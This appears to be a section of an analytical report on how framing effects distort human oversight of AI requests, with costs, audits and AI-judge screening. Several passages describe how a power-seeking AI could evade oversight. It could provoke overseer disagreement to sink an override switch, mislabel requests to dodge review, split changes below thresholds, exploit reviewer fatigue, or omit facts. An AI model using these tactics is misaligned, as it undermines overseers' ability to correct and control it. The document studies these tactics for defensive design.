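Gain and loss framings don't mirror each other in this way. Suppose the approval rate would be m without framing effects, and that the gain framing lowers it by g while the loss framing raises it by l. The average is then m + (l − g)/2, which equals m only if the two effects are equally large. Approval rates of 28% and 78% are compatible with an m of 28%, 53% or 78%, so the average of 53% may be a poor estimate of m.

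A senior panel can spend more time on the request and may have the authority to settle a conflict of values that an individual overseer can't. Its members are still susceptible to framing, and they may defer to earlier verdicts. In experiments by Tsuchiya and Baba, 348 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, with advice from AI models. People relied too much on the advisers when the advisers strongly agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. Panel members should therefore give their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

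Postponing the decision is useful if someone will learn something in the meantime, for example by running another drill. Without a task and a deadline, postponing becomes a rejection that nobody has to justify. If a severe shortage comes before the decision, the manual procedure will be used even if overseers would have preferred the controller.

The best rule also depends on why the verdicts changed. Asking again can correct a misreading, but it won't settle a conflict of values.

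### Showing both framings and asking again

In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 451 people awaiting jury duty in Philadelphia to see graphs of survival, mortality or both. Those who saw both, or only survival, answered questions about the graphs more accurately than those who saw only mortality. Peng, He and colleagues (2013) report in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* that the same two groups were also more likely to choose preventive surgery.

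Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 404 first-year medical students in China. Surgery killed half the patients immediately but left 40 of 100 alive after five years. Radiation killed nobody at first but left only 20 of 100 alive after five years. The students rated their choice from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery).

| What the students read | Choosing for themselves | Advising a patient |
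|---|---|---|
| Numbers surviving | 2.64 | 3.41 |
| Both | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| Numbers dying | 2.28 | 2.16 |

The framing effect was significant only among students who were advising a patient. This is the more worrying result for oversight, because overseers also decide for other people. Among these students, answers to the combined version were closer to the survival answers than to the mortality answers. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes another study with this pattern, in which people who read only negative figures found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did people who read positive or mixed figures.

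Showing both framings therefore doesn't necessarily produce an answer halfway between them. If the same happened with the grid, overseers who saw the combined version would answer much like those who saw only the gain framing, and most would reject the controller. But choosing between cancer treatments is different from choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, so designers would have to test this. The combined version may have helped in Armstrong's study partly because the mortality graphs were harder to understand. The grid's numbers are simple, so there is less confusion to clear up.

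An experiment Druckman published in 2004 tested whether opposing framings and discussion reduce framing effects. Some participants read a problem in one framing, while others also read the opposite framing before answering. Others discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read either the same framing or different ones. Opposing framings and mixed groups greatly reduced framing effects and often eliminated them. Discussion in same-framing groups worked less reliably.

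For the grid, designers could ask overseers who had read different framings to discuss the decision together. The overseers might notice considerations they had missed, but they might just follow the most confident speaker. Collecting verdicts privately after the discussion would reduce the pressure to conform, although the verdicts would no longer be independent.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a second conversation can repair a decision that depended on wording. In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang considers a patient who agrees to a treatment when told it has a 90% chance of survival but would refuse it if told it has a 10% chance of death. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how dangerous cycling is, but medical consent has to be informed because the stakes are higher and doctors know much more than patients. Chwang argues that the same reasons require doctors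 to deal with framing effects. These reasons also apply to AI oversight, where the stakes can be high and the presenter may know far more than the overseer.

Chwang rejects three apparent solutions:

- Doctors could ask what the patient would choose if framing had no effect. They usually can't find out, and a hypothetical agreement isn't consent.
- Doctors could give both figures. But patients may cling to whichever comes first, so "90% survival, 10% mortality" and "10% mortality, 90% survival" become two new framings.
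- Doctors could use a neutral format, such as a pie chart. But a patient might focus on whichever part is red, and nothing makes the chart's answer more genuine than the others.

Chwang instead wants doctors to remove the framing effect, so that the patient would give the same answer under any framing. They could explain how framing works, or have patients list the advantages and disadvantages of each option. Chwang cites a study in which a questionnaire of this kind eliminated framing effects in medical decisions. Chwang suggests that an honest attempt, even if it fails, may be enough to make the consent valid, depending on what consent is for.

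*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that teaching people about biases rarely removes them. The experiments with philosophers support this, since those who knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them. The paper also argues that equivalent framings neither deceive nor coerce. Doctors have to frame a choice somehow, so they should use the framing that leads patients towards what the patients themselves want.

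This argument relies on the doctor's duty to benefit the patient. An AI system with unknown aims may have no such duty, so its overseers have less reason to accept its steering. Chwang's fallback of an honest attempt is also less suitable for oversight. It might show enough respect for a patient deciding about their own body, but it doesn't help clinics that lose power because an overseer's verdict still depended on the wording.

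Designers can test whether asking overseers again removes the framing effect. They could show every overseer both framings in random order and have them list the case for each option before answering. If approval still depends on which framing came first, the effect remains. If approval doesn't depend on the order, that is better evidence that the effect is gone than one overseer giving the same answer twice, provided the group that saw each order is large enough to rule out an important difference.

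### Why a presenter might want disagreement

Let h be the outcome that an honest presentation would bring, f the outcome of the fallback rule, and u(h) and u(f) how much the presenter values each. If the presenter can raise the probability of disagreement by Δ, the expected gain from doing so is

Δ × [u(f) − u(h)]

This is positive whenever the presenter prefers f to h. A fixed fallback therefore removes the incentive only if the presenter never prefers the fallback outcome to the honest one. Designers can't assume this about a system whose aims they don't know. Setting f equal to h in every case would solve the problem, but designers would already need to know the honest verdict.

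Rejection seems to be an exception as a fallback, because a presenter who asks for permission presumably wants it and so gains nothing from disagreement. The presenter has an incentive to cause disagreement only when honest presentation would lead to approval and the presenter would prefer a refusal.

An AI system can benefit when its own proposal fails if someone else asked for that proposal. Suppose the grid operator tells the system to propose a switch that lets staff override the controller. Overseers would approve the switch if it were presented honestly, but a system trying to keep control would benefit from a rejection. If the overseers' verdicts disagree across framings, the proposal fails, and the system can truthfully report that it submitted the proposal.

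A presenter can also benefit from a delay. Postponing a sensor repair might leave the system's mistakes undetected for another month. Overseers who repeatedly refuse modest upgrades might become more willing to accept a much larger one later. Omission bias may also make designers slow to notice the downsides of a refusal.

Choosing the fallback by coin toss when the verdicts disagree doesn't help. Compared with automatic rejection, it halves the gain for a presenter who wants a sound proposal to fail, but it raises a bad proposal's chance of approval from zero to 50%.

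### Making disagreement less useful

When verdicts disagree, designers can use a fallback that depends on the type of decision. The fallback could be to reject requests that would give the AI system more power and approve those that would add an override switch or more monitoring. This opposes what a power-seeking system would probably want, but it relies on a guess about the system's aims. Some safety measures are badly designed, so automatic approval should apply only to changes that staff can easily undo.

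Someone other than the presenter would have to classify the requests. Otherwise the system could describe a new power as a safety measure, or combine the two in one proposal. Designers could require separate requests for changes with different fallbacks.

A second round with independent writers reduces the incentive more directly. New writers prepare the framings and new overseers judge them, so disagreement in the first round leads to another chance at an honest verdict. If the second round also ends in disagreement with probability r, the presenter's expected gain falls to

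Δ × r × [u(f) − u(h)]

plus whatever the delay is worth. If r is 20%, four fifths of the original incentive disappears. The writers need to return to the underlying records, because the presenter may have caused the disagreement by submitting vague or misleading facts. The designers also need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the second round fails. For the grid, staff could keep using the manual procedure for two more weeks, then let a senior panel decide.

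Tracking disagreement can expose a presenter that provokes it often. If 15% of comparable requests from other sources produce disagreement but 30% of one system's requests do, detecting the difference takes about 118 requests in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The requests must be of the same kind, because an honest system that handles difficult trade-offs will also produce more disagreement. But a system that provokes disagreement only once, on the request that matters most to it, will barely change the totals.

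Designers could also penalize the presenter for each disagreement, for example by lowering its reward in training. If the penalty is c, provoking a disagreement is worthwhile only when u(f) − u(h) is greater than c. But this would also penalize honest presenters, especially those that handle hard cases. A system whose hard cases produce disagreement half the time would receive five times the average penalty per request of one whose easy cases produce it 10% of the time.

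That gives the system a reason to avoid asking about hard cases, or to make them look easy. It might leave out the fact that makes a decision difficult, so that overseers agree because they haven't seen it. Training would then reward selective reporting that comparing framings cannot detect.

A fairer penalty would apply only to disagreement beyond what arises when independent writers frame the same requests. This would spare honest presenters of hard cases and still penalise a presenter whose wording causes the disagreement. It would miss a presenter who causes disagreement through the facts submitted, because the independent writers' framings would then produce it too. To catch that, investigators would have to compare the submission with the original records.

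## What the check costs and which decisions should get it

A busy AI system might submit a thousand requests a day, and the full check multiplies the reading that each one requires. The daily reading time is

decisions × framings × overseers per framing × minutes per reading

The table assumes that each reading takes six minutes.

| Arrangement | Readings a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer and one framing for every decision | 1,000 | 100 |
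| Four framings and five overseers per framing for every decision | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| The full check for 5% of decisions, one reviewer for the rest | 1,950 | 195 |

If each person works eight hours a day, these arrangements need about 13, 250 and 25 people. Even the one that needs 250 can detect only very large effects in any single decision, because it has just five overseers per framing.

Somebody also has to write the framings. At 15 minutes each, writing four framings for each of 50 decisions takes 50 hours, which raises the total time for the third arrangement from 195 to 245 hours a day. Templates or a model could reduce this time.

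The check also causes delay, because a request with twenty overseers has to wait for the slowest. If each overseer independently has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, all twenty will do so only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Operators in the middle of a power shortage may not have that long. For recurring emergencies, designers could test the framings beforehand with practice requests.

### Tired reviewers

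Multiplying the numbers this way assumes that overseers read the last request of the day as carefully as the first, and recent evidence suggests they don't. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

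Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own files were at stake, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier.

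People can do better than this, though still not well. In an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who judged each action as it came up approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in prompts, or about 40%.

Reviewers of real software also become more lenient with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.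 But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, as one would expect if they were reading less closely.

Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of those the agent acted on automatic approval. However, approving fewer actions individually doesn't necessarily mean supervising less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often.

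More review can even make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 50 requests before tiring, the best policy sent 72% of 125 agent actions for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it, so the exact percentages are of little use. But at six minutes a reading, an overseer gets through 80 requests in eight hours, and on the same curve would be only 40% reliable by the end.

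If agreement across framings rises over the course of a shift, designers should suspect that tired overseers have started approving everything.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and reviewing related actions in batches. Cutting routine reviews might help more. In the 195-hour arrangement, 95 hours go to single reviews of decisions that never get the full check. If a classifier handled most of those, overseers could give the remaining decisions more attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and replacing a power grid's emergency procedure is at least as serious.

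### When the check is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a verdict depends on the framing and is wrong, r the chance that the check would correct it, L the loss this would avoid, and c the extra cost of the check. A decision should get the check when

q × r × L > c

The full check takes about 2.65 hours more than a single review because it adds 19 readings and three framings. At $60 an hour, c is $159. If q is 5% and r is 50%, the check is worthwhile when the loss exceeds about $6,400. If q is 0.5% and r is the same, the loss has to exceed about $64,000.

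The check can also overturn sound verdicts, for example when noise makes overseers disagree and the fallback rule rejects a good proposal. If this has a 10% chance of happening and costs $2,000 each time, c rises by $200 and the first threshold rises to about $14,400. Delay adds to c in the same way.

Nobody will know q and r precisely at first, but rough guesses are often enough because the possible losses vary so widely, from a few minutes' work to a regional blackout. Designers can refine the guesses by pooling results from earlier requests of the same kind.

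Four features of a request help to estimate these quantities:

- **Stakes.** L includes losses to everyone affected, so for the grid it includes harm to patients and not just the operator's repair bill.
- **Reversibility.** If staff can restore a deleted file from a backup in ten minutes, L is about ten minutes' work. If approving the controller means dismantling the manual procedure, L includes every shortage until someone rebuilds it.
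- **Novelty.** Overseers are less likely to have a settled view of an unfamiliar request, so q is higher. Designers also have no earlier results to draw on.
- **A close first vote.** When opinion is evenly divided, a moderate framing effect can change the outcome.

A change of framing is more likely to change the verdict when overseers are closely divided. Suppose five overseers decide by majority, and another framing lowers the approval rate by 22 percentage points. The chance that the majority approves falls from 68% to 28% if the rate started at 60%, but only from almost 100% to 87% if it started at 95%.

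However, finding out how close the vote is by having five overseers review each of 1,000 decisions would take 500 hours. Designers could first use the other three features to pick 100 candidates, have five overseers vote on each, and then show the other three framings to 15 more overseers for each of the 50 closest. Including single reviews of the remaining 900 decisions, this would take 215 hours. The first vote should use a framing drawn at random, because a presenter who chose the framing could make the vote on a close decision lopsided and so avoid the check.

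### Who sorts the requests

An AI system that benefits from approval has the same reason to slant the triage as the framing. If its own description determines which decisions get the check, it can call the controller "a routine software update" and the decision will get only a single review. Even an accurate description can hide what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run an ordinary-looking setup script, where approval authorised whatever code the script contained.

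Whoever sorts the requests should therefore look at what the action would change. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or a private destination, because the same upload could be routine or a leak. For the grid, software could check which equipment a request affects and whether staff can undo the change. Requests it can't classify should go to a person.

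The system's stated confidence is not a safe guide either. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that the best policy for a fact-checking task let the AI decide when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, they estimated that the best policy would send far fewer cases to people and barely improve on full automation. But their method assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate, which designers can't take for granted when the AI gains from a particular answer.

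Confidence can also fail to identify the right cases even when nobody is slanting it. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of using confidence to choose between a human panel's answer and a model's. Perfect choices would have been right on 78% of questions, compared with 65% for the model alone. Even with the best selection policy in each of the 260 cases, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall.

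Rules that users write in advance can leave gaps too. In the first 94 usable submissions to the study of permission policies, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts as they came up. Only 16 people wrote their own rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 10 to 40 points).

### Splitting one decision into many

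Any threshold based on the possible loss creates a loophole. If the threshold is $14,400, a system can avoid the check by splitting a change with a possible loss of $100,000 into ten requests of $10,000 each. The grid system could submit a request to install the controller on Monday, another to connect it to the backup supply on Wednesday and a third to retire the manual procedure a week later. Reviewers would also find each request more awkward to refuse after approving the previous one.

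People may also judge a whole plan more critically than its parts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But a plan lets them see the combined effect of its steps.

Designers can close the loophole by adding up the possible losses from related requests. If the total over the past 90 days passes the threshold, the combined change gets the full check, including a description of where all the steps lead. Someone other than the AI system has to decide which requests are related, perhaps by grouping those that affect the same equipment. Designers should assign the whole project's possible loss to the step after which staff can't easily go back.

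Splitting also wears reviewers down. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer who could handle 25 actions before tiring. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions. The result depends on the same assumed fatigue curve, but it suggests that designers should watch for sudden increases in the number of requests.

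### Random audits

Triage can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody tests the decisions it leaves out. Designers can find out what it misses by giving the full check to a random 2% of the other 950 decisions. That is 19 audits a day, which add about 36 hours of reading.

A single audit reveals little, but 20 working days yield 380 audits, with 1,900 verdicts on each framing. That is roughly enough to detect an average gap of 5 points between two framings. If a gap appears, designers can look for the kinds of request that cause it and add them to the list for the full check.

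Audits also make splitting riskier for the AI system. A single request has a 2% chance of being audited, but the chance that at least one of ten requests is audited is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Neither the system nor the overseers should know which requests were selected, since overseers might read those more carefully than the rest. As with random investigations of the facts, a single disastrous request will probably not be audited.

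Auditing a decision before anyone acts on it can stop a bad decision but delays the action. Auditing it afterward causes no delay but can only improve future decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, and systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many decisions. A later audit may be enough for reversible requests, but the audit should come first for irreversible ones.

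Comparing verdicts across framings doesn't distinguish a settled opinion from a reflex. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and responding to missed errors with a break, a rotation or retraining. An overseer who keeps approving planted requests to cut power to every clinic isn't reading them, even if their verdicts are consistent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff.

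### Stopping early

If any disagreement triggers the fallback rule, overseers can stop reading framings once two verdicts differ. Suppose a request gets up to four framings with one verdict each, and half the framings in the pool lead to rejection. Stopping at the first disagreement reduces the average number of readings from 4 to 2.75. If the framing makes no difference and each verdict has a 10% chance of error, the average falls only to 3.55. Early stopping therefore saves least on requests that pass, which will probably be the majority.

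Designers can save more by starting with the framings most likely to produce different verdicts, such as one that describes gains and one that describes losses, but they will then have fewer verdicts to help explain the disagreement.

Stopping early is more complicated when designers compare approval rates between groups. If they run an ordinary significance test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Using a stricter significance level of about 1.6% for each test brings it back to 5%.

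Stopping early because the first framings agree is riskier. If a quarter of the framings in the pool would reverse the verdict, a random sample of two will include none of them 56% of the time, and a sample of four will include none 32% of the time. Designers should stop early on agreement only when the stakes are low.

### AI judges as a screen

Designers could also show the framings to AI judges first and send people only the requests on which the judges' answers change. Running the judges is cheap enough to cover all 1,000 decisions. This screening would work only if the judges were swayed by the same framings that sway people.

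AI judges do react to wording. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on four tasks, such as detecting toxic text, and asked each question in a positive and a negated form. A judge that answers "yes" to "Is this toxic?" should answer "no" to "Is this non-toxic?". On average, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself 5.7% of the time and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B 66% of the time. Meta's Llama models tended to answer "yes" and OpenAI's "no", so a screen's results could depend on which company's model it uses.

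Gain and loss wording affects models' advice too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,880 prompts from 240 scenarios in areas such as medicine and finance. One framing might give an 80% chance of success and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their answers changed between the two framings in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the wording mentioned failure. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed more between framings than between repeated runs of the same framing, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the result.

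A screen that recorded only reversals between "yes" and "no" would therefore miss almost all of these changes. Probabilities can reveal even more. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. In the disease problem, Jev chose the sure programme 100% of the time under the gain framing and 97% under the loss framing, but its probability for the gamble was 34 points higher under the loss framing. In an adapted version, the loss framing lowered that probability by about 11 points. So a shift in probability can show that Jev is sensitive to the wording without showing which way people would move.

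### Whether models predict people

In direct comparisons, framing has swayed language models more than people. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, in scenarios that put 600 people, $600,000, 600 units of equipment or 600 hectares at risk. With no further information, the six models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gaps shrank when the models could read two short cards about the options, though most of the cards' content counted against the gamble. Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after opening at most one card. That figure is rough, because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios covered different topics.

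*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on another set of gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. No leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. If these models were used to screen requests, the reasoning models could clear some that would sway overseers, and the conversational models could flag many that wouldn't.

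People and models can also be sensitive to different things. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional framing affected models making decisions under institutional rules roughly a hundredth as much as it usually affects people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the details of moral dilemmas for 22 models and 132 people. Most models responded most strongly when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, while people responded most when the dilemma involved somebody close to them, which made them 12 points more willing to break the rule. These variations change the situation as well as its description, so they are only indirect evidence about equivalent framings.

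Other results are more promising. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found the same correlation for reactions to differently framed news stories, but the simulated effects were much larger than the real ones, averaging 0.64 standard deviations rather than 0.10. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), three LLMs misjudged effect sizes by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the error of simple statistical models.

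So models seem better at ranking effects than at measuring them, and ranking may be enough for a screen. But those experiments mostly compared messages with different content, and ranking descriptions that contain the same facts is probably harder.

Designers can measure how well a screen works by comparing its predictions with the results of their random audits. Suppose framing would change the verdict on 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the screen flags 60 of those along with 90 of the other 900. A random 50 of the flagged decisions would include about 20 with unstable verdicts, compared with about 5 in a random 50 of all decisions. But the screen would miss the other 40 unstable verdicts, so it should only add decisions to the list for the full check, never remove one that is there because of its stakes.

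The usual ways of improving an AI judge could make it a worse screen. Zhang and colleagues found that putting probabilities into a standard form before the model answered reduced changes in its answers between framings from 34.2% to 6.7%. This consistency is useful when the model's own advice matters, but if a phrase like "20% chance of not succeeding" no longer affects the model, designers can't use it to learn that the phrase might affect their overseers.
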